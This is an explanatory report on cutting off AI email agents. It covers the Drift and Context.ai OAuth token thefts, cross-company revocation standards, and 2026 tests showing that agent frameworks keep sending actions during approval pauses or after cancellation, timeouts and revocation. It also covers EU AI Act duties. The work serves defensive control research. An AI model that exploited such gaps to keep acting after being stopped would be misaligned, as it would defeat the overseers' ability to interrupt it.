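A fraudulent invoice does far more harm than a late reply, so the administrator should disable the agent even when the alarm is probably false. This might not be the right choice if the same credential also ran payroll. Giving each agent its own identity avoids that problem and makes it reasonable to let a program disable an agent automatically, because a mistake stops only one agent.

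Switching off every agent in the organisation is harder to justify. Microsoft warns that some of its own products may fail without agent identities, and that a lasting ban may lead teams to build agents under generic application identities, which are harder to recognise in the logs. It recommends running the blocking policies in report-only mode first to see what they would stop. An organisation can do this in advance and leave the policies ready to switch on in an emergency.

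## The Salesloft Drift theft: revoking mailbox tokens held by a vendor

The sequence for cutting off an agent in Microsoft 365 or Google Workspace starts from an entry in the organisation's own logs. In August 2025, however, many organisations learned from outsiders that thieves had stolen tokens used by Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. The thieves took the tokens from Drift's owner, Salesloft, which held them for the services that customers had connected to Drift. Many customers had connected Salesforce, where they kept contact details and support cases, and some had also connected employees' mailboxes through a feature called Drift Email.

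### Two integrations, revoked eight days apart

Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, set out the dates for Google's threat intelligence group.

| Date (2025) | Salesforce integration | Email integration |
|---|---|---|
| 8 August | Earliest known theft of data | |
| 9 August | | Thieves access email in some Google Workspace accounts |
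| 18 August | Latest known theft of data | |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke Drift's tokens | No action reported |
| 26 August | Google publishes its report | No action reported |
| 28 August | | Google confirms the theft and announces that it has revoked the Drift Email tokens |

The Salesforce thefts affected more than 700 organisations, according to SC Media. Google said the thieves accessed email in "a very small number" of accounts. They could reach only accounts connected to Drift.

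Salesloft told customers in a notice on 20 August, which is still on its Trust Center, that the problem did not affect anyone who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce. Google repeated this in its report of 26 August. A company that used only Drift Email therefore had two assurances that it did not need to revoke its tokens, although thieves had used Drift Email tokens 11 days before the first notice.

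The mailboxes were exposed for up to 19 days. Google gives only one date of access, 9 August, so the thieves may have taken everything they wanted that day. In that case, revoking the email tokens on 20 August would not have protected any email. If the thieves kept coming back, it would have shut them out eight days sooner. Nobody could tell on 20 August which was true, so there was good reason to revoke both sets of tokens that day.

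### How the thieves reached the tokens

Salesloft said the thieves had access to its GitHub account from March to June 2025, and that they downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated workflows there. They then entered Drift's environment on Amazon's cloud service and took the customers' tokens. In September, CyberScoop pointed out that Salesloft had not explained how the thieves got into the GitHub account. The final summary of the investigation by Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, adds that they used GitHub access tokens to search for secrets, but it does not explain how they got those tokens.

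Mandiant dates the intrusion from 22 March to 5 September, the day Salesloft took Drift offline. The summary doesn't describe any specific activity after 20 August, so the end date may only mark when Salesloft finished shutting the thieves out. Even so, that date makes one of Salesloft's early instructions look unwise. After revoking the Salesforce tokens on 20 August, Salesloft asked administrators to reconnect their accounts. Reconnecting would have put new tokens in the product from which thieves had just stolen the old ones, at least six days before Mandiant started work. A later notice similarly told customers to revoke their old API keys and reconnect with new ones, but by September Salesloft was telling them only to revoke.

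There is no report that the thieves took any of the replacement tokens. Still, a customer in this position should leave the vendor disconnected until it can explain how the thieves got in.

### Who could revoke what

| Party | What it could cut off | What it could not |
|---|---|---|
| Salesloft | All of Drift's OAuth access, by replacing the keys with which Drift identified itself | API keys that customers had created in other services |
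| Google | Drift Email's tokens for every Workspace customer | Drift's access to Salesforce |
| Salesforce | Drift's access to Salesforce and to its other products, such as Slack | Drift's access to mailboxes |
| A customer | Its own grants to Drift at each service, and its own API keys | Any other customer's grants |

Replacing Drift's keys works because a program like Drift normally has to identify itself with its key when it uses a refresh token, so a thief who has the token but not the new key can't renew access. But an access token the thief already holds may keep working until it expires, and a thief who is still inside the vendor's systems can take the new key too. Salesloft reported in its notice about taking Drift offline that it had replaced all the keys it managed and that this had invalidated the affected tokens.

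A customer could disconnect Drift without waiting for any of the other three. Workday, which makes business software, learned of the problem on 23 August. It disconnected Drift, invalidated Drift's tokens and began removing related integrations, five days before Google confirmed the email theft.

Elastic's experience was the opposite of what Salesloft's first notice described. Its Salesforce data was untouched, but the thieves may have had read-only access to one inbox through Drift Email. Nobody had told Elastic it was affected, but it investigated because it used Drift and had read the public reports. It found a few messages in the inbox containing passwords or keys that might still work, and it warned the customers concerned. With read-only access, the thieves couldn't have sent or deleted anything, but revoking Drift's token didn't disable the credentials in those messages.

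### What customers could learn from their own logs

When thieves use a stolen Drift token, the log shows Drift's client ID, just as it does for Drift's own requests. The network address can distinguish the two. Salesloft published the addresses from which Drift connected to other services and told customers to treat any successful connection made with a Drift token from another address as suspect.

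This is a better test than looking for known bad addresses. Larsen and colleagues listed 20, but 18 were exit points of Tor, an anonymity network, and a thief can easily switch to another exit point. So they recommended searching for any Tor address. They also began publishing indicators two days before they confirmed the email theft, so a mailbox could have been compromised even if its log contained none of the listed addresses. In Microsoft 365, the comparison would need the Graph or sign-in log rather than Purview.

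Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company, published the most detailed reconstruction of the theft by a customer. It covers only Salesforce, but it includes a timeline. The thieves logged in at 22:14 UTC on 12 August. Over the next few days they counted records, studied how the support team handled cases and checked the API limits. On 17 August they exported the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes. They deleted the export job 24 seconds later, but Cloudflare was able to reconstruct the theft from the remaining logs.

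Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens three days after that export, and Cloudflare learned of the problem three days later. A quicker response to the export would hardly have helped, because the export took less than the five minutes Exchange typically needs to reject a revoked token. An alert on the first login from an unfamiliar address would have given Cloudflare four and a half days to act before the export. Cloudflare later found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text and replaced them all.

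A service can also refuse such logins automatically. McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a law firm's advice to clients, passes on two recommendations from the identity company Okta: accepting an integration's requests only from approved network addresses, and binding each token to a private key that the program must prove it holds whenever it uses the token. Either measure would stop a thief who has only the token, but not one who sends requests from the vendor's own servers and can use the key there.

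### The Vercel and Context.ai theft of 2026

A similar theft in 2026 began with Context.ai's "AI Office Suite", whose agents could act in a user's other applications. An employee of Vercel, a web hosting company, signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, although Vercel itself was not a customer. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), Vercel's settings appear to have let the employee grant this much access to the company's Google Workspace.

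| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| About February | Malware steals credentials from a Context.ai employee |
| March | An intruder takes OAuth tokens from Context.ai's cloud environment and uses one to get into the Vercel employee's Google account |
| March | Context.ai detects and stops the intrusion, and informs one customer |
| 19 April | Vercel discloses the breach. Context.ai announces that the intruder had probably taken users' tokens as well |

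The dates before April come mainly from Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026), which marks whether each event is confirmed. The intruder used the employee's Google account to reach Vercel's internal systems and read some customers' settings, which can include passwords and API keys.

Context.ai hired investigators in March and shut down the cloud environment the intruder had entered. This removed the vendor's copies of the tokens, but the intruder had already taken copies that still worked at Google. Context.ai recognised the token theft only in April, with the help of information from Vercel. A vendor that finds an intruder near its token store should assume the intruder has taken every token in it and ask the issuing services to revoke them, even without evidence that anyone has used one.

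The sources allow only a rough comparison of response times. In the Drift case, 19 days passed between the mailbox access and Google's confirmation. The intruder entered the Vercel employee's account sometime in March, between 19 and 49 days before Vercel's disclosure. Neither company has published when the employee's token stopped working, and Vercel may have cut it off well before the announcement. One customer reported that OpenAI warned him on 10 April about a leaked API key he kept only at Vercel. Trend Micro treats this as a single unconfirmed report, but a warning like that is worth investigating at once.

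Trend Micro also says OAuth tokens survive a password change, but tokens with Gmail scopes usually don't. If the stolen token had a Gmail scope, changing the employee's password might have ended its access, although it wouldn't have undone what the intruder had already reached from the account.

Vercel (2026) published the client ID of Context.ai's application and asked other Google Workspace administrators to check for it, since the theft might affect hundreds of users in many organisations. Administrators can search for a client ID in minutes, but they had to come across Vercel's bulletin first.

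### Sending a revocation from one company to another

In both cases the news spread through web pages and messages between people. The Shared Signals Framework is a standard for sending such news between computers. The OpenID Foundation published the final version in September 2025, along with the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), which defines messages about changes to a user's session. Tulshibagwale (2025), who co-wrote the specifications and is the technology chief of a company in this business, says in *SGNL welcomes the publication of the final Shared Signals and CAEP specifications!* that they took more than six years of work. Microsoft's continuous access evaluation does a similar job between Entra and Microsoft's own services.

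Suppose Maria's agent comes from an outside vendor that exchanges Shared Signals messages with her employer's identity provider, the service where she signs in. Someone steals her laptop, and an administrator ends her session.

1. Before any of this, the identity provider and the vendor have agreed which types of event to exchange and how to deliver them.
2. The identity provider records that the session has ended and creates a "session revoked" message. The message identifies whom it concerns and carries the identity provider's digital signature.
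3. The identity provider sends the message to the vendor's server. Alternatively, the vendor's server asks for new messages at intervals.
4. The vendor's server checks the signature, stores the message and acknowledges it.
5. The vendor's software works out which agent permissions depended on Maria's session and instructs every tool server to refuse them.

The standards cover the message up to the fourth step. The vendor has to build the fifth itself, and the employer can't see if it fails. Liu, Yu and Zhang tested this in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026), using two receiving servers, each responsible for four gateways that controlled agents' tool calls. They blocked one receiver's connection to its gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored the revocation, but its gateways let through 112 of the 225 calls in the test, and all 112 took effect. Once the connection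 was restored, the gateways refused every call. The blocked receiver handled about half the calls by design, so the proportion doesn't indicate how often such faults occur. But the result does mean that Maria's employer shouldn't take an acknowledgement as evidence that her agent has stopped.

In the Drift theft, the useful message would have gone from Salesloft to Google. It would have arrived in seconds but probably wouldn't have saved the eight days, because on 20 August Salesloft believed that only Salesforce customers were affected. Faster messages would have helped more at the next stage, in notifying hundreds of customers. Cloudflare, for example, learned of a revocation three days after it happened.

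#### How far adoption has got

Two products that follow the same final standard may still not work together, since each may support different optional parts of it. *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale and Deshpande, 2024) lists the options that every compatible product would have to support, but it is still a draft. The OpenID Foundation opened a 60-day review of it in July 2026, but the comments led the working group to decide in September to revise the text and start the reviews again (*Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification*, 2026).

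Software support is also uneven. Keycloak, a widely used open-source identity server, can send the messages, but the feature was still experimental in the version Liu and colleagues tested. They also had to write software to match a Keycloak session to an agent's permissions. A company choosing an email agent should ask the vendor which events it accepts and how long its tool servers take to act on them, then check the answers by ending a test user's session.

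### Global Token Revocation

The older OAuth revocation request must come from the program that holds the token, which doesn't help when someone has stolen tokens from the program's maker. In *Global Token Revocation*, Parecki (2026) proposes a request that an outside party, such as an identity provider or a security tool, can send to an authorization server. The request contains only an identifier for a user, such as an email address, and the sender must authenticate itself.

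When the authorization server receives a valid request, it must revoke all the user's refresh tokens and make the user sign in again before it issues new ones. It should also invalidate the access tokens, but Parecki leaves this optional because it isn't always technically possible. The server then replies with the code 204, meaning that revocation has begun. If both sides support Shared Signals, the server can send a "session revoked" message back to the requester when it has finished, which is the reverse of the usual direction.

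The completion message is the most useful part in an emergency, because without it an administrator has to watch the logs to see whether the revocation worked. But it confirms the revocation only at the authorization server. In Liu and colleagues' test, a gateway that was never notified would have kept accepting calls.

The request is also very broad. It revokes every token the user has at that server, including those for unaffected programs. If Maria's laptop is stolen, that is what her employer wants. But if thieves steal tokens from the maker of one agent, using the request would sign every connected employee out of everything to remove a single program. Google was much more precise in the Drift case, where it revoked the tokens issued to one application. The request also doesn't suit app-only access, where there is no user to name.

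A thief who stole a sender's credential for such requests could use it to sign out a whole company. Parecki recommends limiting each credential to this one function and to the users the sender is responsible for. He also recommends that signed requests expire after about five minutes.

Parecki's proposal is an individual draft with no formal standing at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the OAuth standards. It expired in August 2026, and no newer version has replaced it. Companies can still implement it, but an organisation can't expect its email provider to accept the request.

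### When one agent passes its access to another

All these messages need a known recipient, and knowing the recipient becomes difficult when agents pass work to each other. Suppose Maria's agent asks a second agent to find overdue invoices and gives it a token that can only read mail. The second agent hands part of the job to a third, with a token limited to one supplier's messages.

South describes two ways of producing these narrower tokens. In the first, the agent requests each one from the authorization server. The server then has a record of the whole chain, which makes revocation simpler, but every handover takes an extra request. In the second, an agent derives a narrower token from its own without contacting anyone. This is faster and works between companies that share no server. But the authorization server may have no record of the second and third tokens, so if Maria cancels her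 agent's access, there is no clear way to notify whoever holds them.

The paper, which South edited for the OpenID Foundation and to which Tulshibagwale contributed, calls revocation in such chains "largely unsolved". It names Shared Signals as one of several approaches converging on an answer, so it evidently doesn't treat the finished standard as sufficient. Checking the original grant on every request would help, but it would bring back the traffic that the second method avoids.

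#### Limiting the number of uses

Because nobody can guarantee a quick revocation, South suggests limiting how many times an agent can use a credential, instead of relying only on an expiry time. The most a thief can do is then the smaller of two numbers:

maximum actions = min(rate × exposure window, uses left)

Gmail's quota allows 300 message reads a minute, so a thief with a credential limited to 50 reads would use them up in ten seconds. The thief could read no more messages with that credential, whether the vendor noticed the theft that afternoon or 19 days later.

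How much a usage limit helps depends on what it counts. The thieves exported the text of Cloudflare's support cases in a single job, so a limit for email should count messages read and recipients addressed as well as API calls.

South doesn't specify who keeps the count. If Maria's agent passes copies of a 50-use token to ten other agents and each copy has its own counter, those agents can use it 500 times in total. A shared counter prevents this, but the agents or the mailbox service must then contact it for every action. The limit must also still apply after the token is renewed. Tokens like Drift's came with refresh tokens, and if a thief can use one to get another 50 reads whenever the first 50 run out, the thief's reads are not limited.

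Reading is the hardest action to limit this way, because an agent that summarises a busy inbox may legitimately open hundreds of messages a day, and a thief could then open just as many. Sending is easier to limit. If the mail gateway in Zhao's invented audit accepted each permission only once, a thief who stole one could at most send the approved attachment to the approved recipient.

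## Tests of what still happens after an agent is stopped or its access revoked

A limit on how often an agent can use a credential restricts only its future requests. When someone stops the agent, it may already be halfway through sending an email, or it may have given one to another program to send on Friday. Several papers from 2026 tested what happens to work like this. None of them used a real mailbox; they tested actions on things such as log entries, files and database rows. The email examples below illustrate the same failures.

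### Stop functions in six frameworks

Developers often build agents on a framework, a software library that carries out the model's tool calls and has functions for pausing a run, cancelling it or setting a time limit. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested these functions in six open-source frameworks. Each basic test was a small program, with no language model, that performed an action and used one of these functions. The action added an entry to a list, which showed when it happened and how many times. Before running each test, Khan defined what would count as a failure.

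| Framework | Action during an approval pause | Action repeated after resuming | Action after cancellation | Action after a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes, on a separate thread | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, on a separate thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, on a separate thread | Yes |
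| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, on a separate thread | No |
| CrewAI | Has no approval before an action | Not tested | Yes, on a separate thread | Reports the timeout only after the action finishes |

#### An email sent during an approval pause

Maria asks her agent to change a supplier's bank details and email the supplier to confirm. The model calls both tools at once. The framework pauses the change for Maria's approval but runs the email tool in parallel. She rejects the change, but the supplier has already received an email confirming it.

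All five frameworks that can ask for approval before an action failed this test. The parallel action finished before anyone could have answered the approval request, so a faster decision wouldn't have helped. Khan claims only that the frameworks' documentation leads people to expect a pause to hold back everything, not that this is a bug in every case. Maria thought nothing would happen until she answered, though a framework's developers might fairly reply that nobody had asked for approval of the email.

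Another of Khan's tests ran 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows, each with one approval. While the workflows were paused for approval, all 577 actions on parallel paths in the same step ran, but none of the 363 actions that came after the approval on its own path did. A developer who wants emails to be held should therefore put an approval directly before the send tool, even if the workflow has other approvals.

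#### A duplicate after resuming

Suppose one step of a workflow emails the supplier and then asks Maria to approve a payment. When she approves it, LangGraph reruns the step from the beginning, as its documentation describes, and the supplier gets the email twice. Three other frameworks record completed work and don't repeat it.

LangGraph never repeated a completed action in the random workflows, where each action had its own step. Sending the email in a separate step from the approval request should therefore prevent the duplicate.

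#### An email sent after cancellation or a timeout

Suppose Maria presses "Cancel" while the send tool is connecting to the email service. Her screen shows that the run has ended, but the email goes out two seconds later. In Khan's Python tests, actions went ahead after cancellation in this way when the tool ran on a separate thread, a part of the program that works alongside the rest. The framework stopped waiting for the thread but couldn't interrupt it. Cancellation worked wherever Khan also tested tools written so that Python could interrupt them. In JavaScript, the action went ahead even without a separate thread.

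A timeout can have the same result, and if the agent's software treats the timeout as a failed send and tries again, the supplier may get two copies of the email. The OpenAI framework avoids part of the problem by not allowing a time limit on a tool it can't interrupt.

The agent's trace can also be wrong about an email sent after the agent is stopped. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes a test of Joshi's own agent program in which someone pressed Ctrl-C during a 30-second command. In all three attempts, the program immediately recorded "aborted before completion", but the command kept running and finished its work. If the command had been sending an email, an auditor who relied on the trace would conclude that the email had never gone out, so it is worth checking every "aborted" send against the provider log.

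Some frameworks and protocols don't guarantee that cancelling a task will stop it, though users may assume they do. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) compares the documentation of seven of them. Under the Model Context Protocol, a tool server that receives a cancellation "is not obligated to actually stop the work". Cancellation may also fail under A2A, a protocol for passing tasks between agents.

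### How often models trigger the approval failure

The parallel email goes out only if the model calls several tools at once. To measure how often that leads to an unwanted action, Khan ran four models through LangGraph, 300 times each. The models were real, but the tools returned prepared results and only recorded the action.

| Model | Runs in which the action happened during the pause |
|---|---|
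| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 0 of 300 |
| Total | 215 of 1,200 |

The 18% total is not an estimate for ordinary use, because Khan chose three tasks that had produced many parallel calls in an earlier test of ten. Across all ten, GPT-4o combined a sensitive action with a harmless lookup in 14% of the runs in which it called the sensitive tool, and Claude did so in 4%. The workflow also put the approval and the sensitive action on separate paths, so a parallel call was almost certain to cause the failure, and it did so all 215 times. The experiment is better evidence of how often these models make parallel calls than of how often real workflows have this flaw.

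On more natural tasks, the models mostly made changes one at a time. Khan examined 431 turns in which GPT-4o or Claude called tools in τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations for a shop and an airline. The models often looked up several things at once, but in the 71 turns that included a sensitive action, they never combined it with a lookup. GPT-4o combined two or more changes in 9 of its 52 such turns, while Claude never did.

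When a task asked for two separate actions from the start, such as publishing something and posting a message about it, GPT-4o instead called both tools together in all 500 runs. Many email tasks combine actions in this way, such as refunding a customer and writing to them, or closing an account and notifying its owner. An organisation that uses an agent for such tasks shouldn't rely on the model to take the actions one at a time. The models tested are older, and newer ones may make more or fewer parallel calls.

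Khan also looked for the same failures in public bug reports and found 13 that directly described a failed stop function. The failures included repeated work and a cancelled run that continued to the end. None of the reports described an action that went ahead while someone was deciding whether to approve it. Khan suggests that victims may not have noticed when this happened, but it may also be rare.

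### A gate outside the framework

Khan's proposed repair is SoundGate, a separate program that every tool must ask before it changes anything outside the agent. The tool acts only if the gate releases the action. Each request names the run and the action, for example "confirmation to supplier 118", and includes whether the action needs approval. The gate checks the request in this order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, it refuses.
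2. If it has already released this action, it refuses the duplicate.
3. If someone has rejected the action, it refuses.
4. If the action needs approval, it holds the request until someone decides.
5. Otherwise, it releases the action.

The second rule stops the duplicate email after the agent resumes. The first rule stops the email that a leftover thread tries to send after cancellation, unless the tool has already received its release. For a timeout, the agent's software must also notify the gate that the run is over. The parallel email waits only if the organisation has marked sending as needing approval. Otherwise, the fifth rule lets it through.

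With the gate in place, none of the 1,200 runs produced an action during the pause. Khan also checked that the gate let legitimate work through. In 20 simulated customer-service conversations with automatic approval, it released all 20 changes the agent tried to make, with a median delay of 1.1 milliseconds.

The gate can't detect a duplicate email if the agent's software gives each attempt to send it a new action name, and it refuses the second of two different emails that have the same name. Basing the name on the task and recipient avoids both problems, as long as the agent doesn't need to email the same person twice about the same task.

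#### No path around the gate

All of this depends on every action going through the gate, a condition Khan calls complete mediation. If a developer forgets to connect one email tool, that tool can still send during a pause. Khan wrote a program that searches code for unconnected tools, but it can't find every one.

A stronger method is to have the operating system block the tools' network connections to everything except the gate. A forgotten tool then produces an error instead of an email. Khan tested this, but only with log entries, which needed no network. A real email tool confined this way couldn't reach the email service even after the gate released its message. It is probably more practical to put the gate in the tool server and let only that server hold the mailbox credential.

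If the gate is unavailable, no email goes out, which is the right choice for payments but may be a nuisance for routine replies. The gate also can't recall an action it has released. For example, if it releases the action "schedule this email for Friday" on Thursday, cancelling the run that evening won't stop the email.

### One scheduled email

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, September 2026) deals with work that can continue after an agent's process has ended and an administrator has revoked its credential. For example, a message may be waiting in a queue, a scheduler may have a job for next week, or another agent may hold a token derived from the revoked credential.

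Suppose on Thursday afternoon Maria's agent gives a scheduling service a payment reminder to send at 9:00 on Friday. Maria then finds that the customer has already paid.

| Action on Thursday | Why the reminder may still go out | Late actions accepted in the test |
|---|---|---|
| 16:00, Maria cancels the agent's task and gets an acknowledgement | The scheduler still has the job | 2 of 2 |
| 16:05, an administrator revokes the agent's permission | The agent can't schedule anything new, but the email service still accepts work based on the old permission | 1 of 1 |
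| 16:10, the email service blocks everything based on that permission | It refuses the reminder on Friday | 0 of 2 |

The test used the same kind of scheduled action each time, and the action was already waiting before anyone intervened, so the block at the receiving service probably explains the different result. The block also held in two further cases, one after a restart and one against a program that had loaded its data before the revocation.

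Revoking the agent's access at the authorization server may not stop the reminder. The scheduler may have its own token, or it may check the agent's permission on Thursday but not again on Friday. Even Microsoft's continuous access evaluation, which makes Exchange refuse a revoked user's tokens within minutes, wouldn't necessarily affect a scheduler that signs in under its own identity.

The block works only if the email service can identify which permission a request depends on. Zhu and Wang's test service had this information by design. An ordinary email service that receives a request with the scheduler's own key could identify only the scheduler. Maria's employer would then have to delete the job from the scheduler or block the scheduler altogether.

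#### Work that other people also need

Blocking the scheduler would also stop the emails it sends for Maria's colleagues. Zhu and Wang's method lets a job continue if another current permission is enough to authorise it and the system records the switch to that permission before the job runs. If the reminder needed permission from both Maria and the finance department, the finance department's permission alone wouldn't authorise it.

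A job can also be in transit between two services when an administrator checks them. The agent's queue is empty because the service has just sent the reminder job, and the scheduler's queue is empty because the job hasn't arrived, but the reminder still exists. Zhu and Wang therefore require a record of every handover and a matching record that the receiving service accepted the job, refused it or let it expire.

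A second agent can act on a stopped agent's faulty output even if it never received a job or a token from that agent. In a smart-home test by Zhan and colleagues, one agent produced a faulty schedule and another read it. Blocking the schedule at its source after that prevented none of the wrong lamp commands that followed, which averaged 13 per run. Similarly, a second agent that has already read a wrong list of unpaid invoices can keep sending reminders with its own valid credential after an administrator stops the agent that wrote the list.

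#### Stopped, not stopped or cannot tell

Zhu and Wang's method gives one of three verdicts about a revoked permission:

- **Stopped** ("quiescent") means that every receiving service on an agreed list has a block in place, and that the records account for all earlier work.
- **Not stopped** means there is evidence of something still open, such as Friday's reminder in the scheduler.
- **Cannot tell** ("indeterminate") means that evidence is missing or contradictory. Waiting longer doesn't turn this into "stopped".

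An agent can still be judged "stopped" if the service accepted an email from it before the block, but the records must include that email. The verdict covers only the listed services.

The test suite had 17 cases. Six ended as "stopped", three as "not stopped" and two as "cannot tell". The other six included the two where cancellation alone had falsely appeared to succeed, along with checks on repeated requests and invalid records. All 17 results matched the predictions. The output of a separate checking program, also by Zhu and Wang, agreed with these results, and the program rejected all 44 records that the pair had deliberately altered.

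These results show that the test program follows its own rules. They provide little evidence about real email services, because the program never contacted one and each late-action result comes from only one or two cases.

### When is a revocation complete?

The experiment by Liu and colleagues showed that an acknowledged revocation may never reach the gateways that control an agent's tools. Their paper divides a revocation into six stages, numbered 0 to 5, which the table applies to an agent from an outside vendor.

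| Stage | Evidence | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The identity provider has recorded the revocation | The vendor doesn't know |
| 1 | The message to the vendor is in a queue | It may not arrive |
| 2 | The vendor's server has acknowledged it | The server may not have stored it |
| 3 | The server has stored it | The tool servers may not have received it |
| 4 | Every tool server has confirmed that it now refuses the agent | An email may have gone out before the confirmation |
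| 5 | The email service's own records show no forbidden action during a stated period | Something may happen later, or through a tool server nobody listed |

Liu and colleagues judged eight test cases in three ways, and only one case was really complete. Treating stage 3 as completion wrongly passed the other seven, and treating stage 4 as completion wrongly passed five. Requiring all the evidence passed only the complete case. That perfect score is unsurprising because they designed both the cases and the method, but the errors show why a confirmation from every tool server isn't enough. If an email went out before the last confirmation arrived, the verdict remains "violated".

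The researchers also repeated the main experiment with an agent that chose its own actions. The agent used GPT-4.1 mini to work on files and a database, and they revoked its access after its first tool call. In 20 runs where the revocation reached the gateways, the agent made 31 more calls and the gateways refused them all. In 20 runs where it didn't, the agent made 344 more calls. All of them went through, and 145 changed a file or the database. The failure therefore also occurred when an agent chose its own calls instead of following a script. However, the agent completed few of its tasks correctly, and the researchers again caused the fault on purpose.

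The two methods would catch different problems in Maria's case. If her employer watched the email service for an hour on Thursday, as in stage 5, it would see no forbidden email and might declare the agent stopped, even though the reminder was still due on Friday. Zhu and Wang's list of outstanding work would include the reminder. But that list depends on each service reporting accurately, while stage 5 uses an independent record of what happened.

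### Test programs and live services

| Test | What was real | What was artificial |
|---|---|---|
| Khan's basic tests | The six frameworks | The actions were list entries, and no model took part |
| Khan's 1,200 runs | The models and LangGraph | The tool results and the actions |
| Joshi's cancellation test | The agent program and the command | A single program, tested three times |
| Zhu and Wang's 17 cases | A running test program | The services, permissions and actions |
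| Liu and colleagues' experiments | Keycloak (the identity server), files and a database. The main experiment ran on rented cloud computers | The gateways and the fault |

Liu and colleagues ran the test that most closely resembled a live service. They ran the main experiment 30 times on each of two separate sets of 16 cloud computers and got the same result every time, which makes the mechanism more certain.

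### What to check before declaring an agent stopped

An organisation can't run Zhu and Wang's full method with today's email services, but it can ask the same questions after disabling the agent and revoking its access.

1. **What did the agent hand over?** Use the agent trace and the tool server's log to list scheduled emails, queued messages, recurring jobs, other agents it gave work to and any tokens it passed on.
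2. **What happened to each item?** Get the answer from the service that would carry it out. "Cancellation requested" doesn't count. The item should be deleted, blocked, already sent, or continuing under someone else's permission.
3. **Does the old access fail everywhere?** Make a harmless request, such as reading a test message, through every tool server the agent used. If one request succeeds, the agent's access hasn't ended.
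4. **Has anything happened since?** Search the provider log for actions after the cut-off, allowing for the log's delay. Include the scheduler's credential as well as the agent's, and keep an alert running until the last scheduled time has passed.
5. **Which verdict fits?** Record "stopped", "not stopped" or "cannot tell", with the time and the services it covers.

To find faults before an emergency, Joshi recommends stopping a test run at each stage: before the model's reply, during it, while an approval request is open, during a tool call and while the software waits to retry. The approval test needs about 30 repetitions because the result can depend on timing. It should check whether the approval request stays on the screen after the stop and whether a late click on "Allow" still runs the action. For an email agent, the tester should use a test mailbox and compare the trace with the provider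 log after each stop.

If the scheduling vendor can't confirm on Thursday evening whether it still has Maria's reminder, the verdict is "cannot tell". Her employer can then either block the scheduler's access to the mailbox by 9:00 on Friday or accept that the customer may get the email.

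## The EU AI Act's logging duties, and the legal force of emails already sent

Revoking an agent's access doesn't cancel the promises it has already made by email, and the organisation may need records of them long afterwards. The EU AI Act requires some organisations to keep such records, but its strictest rules cover only systems it classes as "high-risk". Most email agents probably won't be high-risk, though one that sorts job applications probably will.

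The Act's duties for high-risk AI haven't started. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, and a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In July 2026 the EU postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028, according to the amendment's official text on EUR-Lex. The Future of Life Institute's copy of Article 19 still shows the original date of 2 August 2026.

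For an agent already on the market when the Act's duties start, those duties apply only if the agent's design later changes significantly. The provision doesn't define a significant change, so it's unclear whether replacing the agent's language model counts. Vendors and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change.

### What the Act requires

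The Act divides the duties between a system's "provider", the company that develops it or sells it under its own name, and its "deployer", the organisation that uses it. For an email agent, the provider is usually the vendor and the deployer is usually the employer. An email service isn't the agent's provider just because it hosts the mailbox.

| Article | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Vendor | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
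| 13 | Vendor | Where relevant, explain how to collect, store and interpret the logs |
| 14 | Vendor | Make it possible for people to monitor, override and interrupt the system |
| 19 | Vendor | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| 26 | Employer | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months, assign competent people to oversee the system, and suspend its use if it may present a risk |

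The European Commission's *Article 12*, a page of its online guide to the Act, gives three purposes for the logs: identifying risks and major changes to the system, helping the vendor monitor it after sale, and helping the employer monitor it in use. It specifies minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, so the vendor of a hiring agent has to work out which fields serve the three purposes. The article does not require a tamper-evident log.

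A 2026 paper, *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, argues that the usual technical logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from confusion over who was responsible or from oversight that nobody exercised. When a recruiter approves a rejection, for example, a hiring agent's log would have to record whether the recruiter opened the application first, as well as the click on "Approve". Article 12's wording doesn't settle whether a regulator would demand this.

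#### Which logs must the employer keep?

The European Commission's *Article 26* covers logs that the high-risk system generates automatically, to the extent the employer controls them. If the agent runs on the vendor's computers, the vendor may hold the only complete record. Article 13, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires instructions that should explain how to collect the logs. An employer should still make sure its contract gives it access to them during an incident.

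On a plain reading, the duty doesn't cover the email service's own log, because the agent doesn't generate it. An employer could therefore comply by keeping the agent's trace and letting the email service's log expire. With a tool server like postmark-mcp, the employer would then lose the log that showed the hidden recipient, which the agent's trace missed. Keeping both logs for the same period is better. Purview's standard 180-day retention is one to four days shorter than six calendar months, so the employer would need to export its entries before they expire.

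#### The stop button

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system can interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it "in a safe state". The requirement applies "as appropriate and proportionate". The article sets no time limit and doesn't mention revoking credentials.

A button that ends the agent's process but leaves 200 rejection emails queued would be hard to call a safe halt. Khan's tests suggest that a framework's cancel function may not be enough, so a vendor should test the button and keep the results as evidence.

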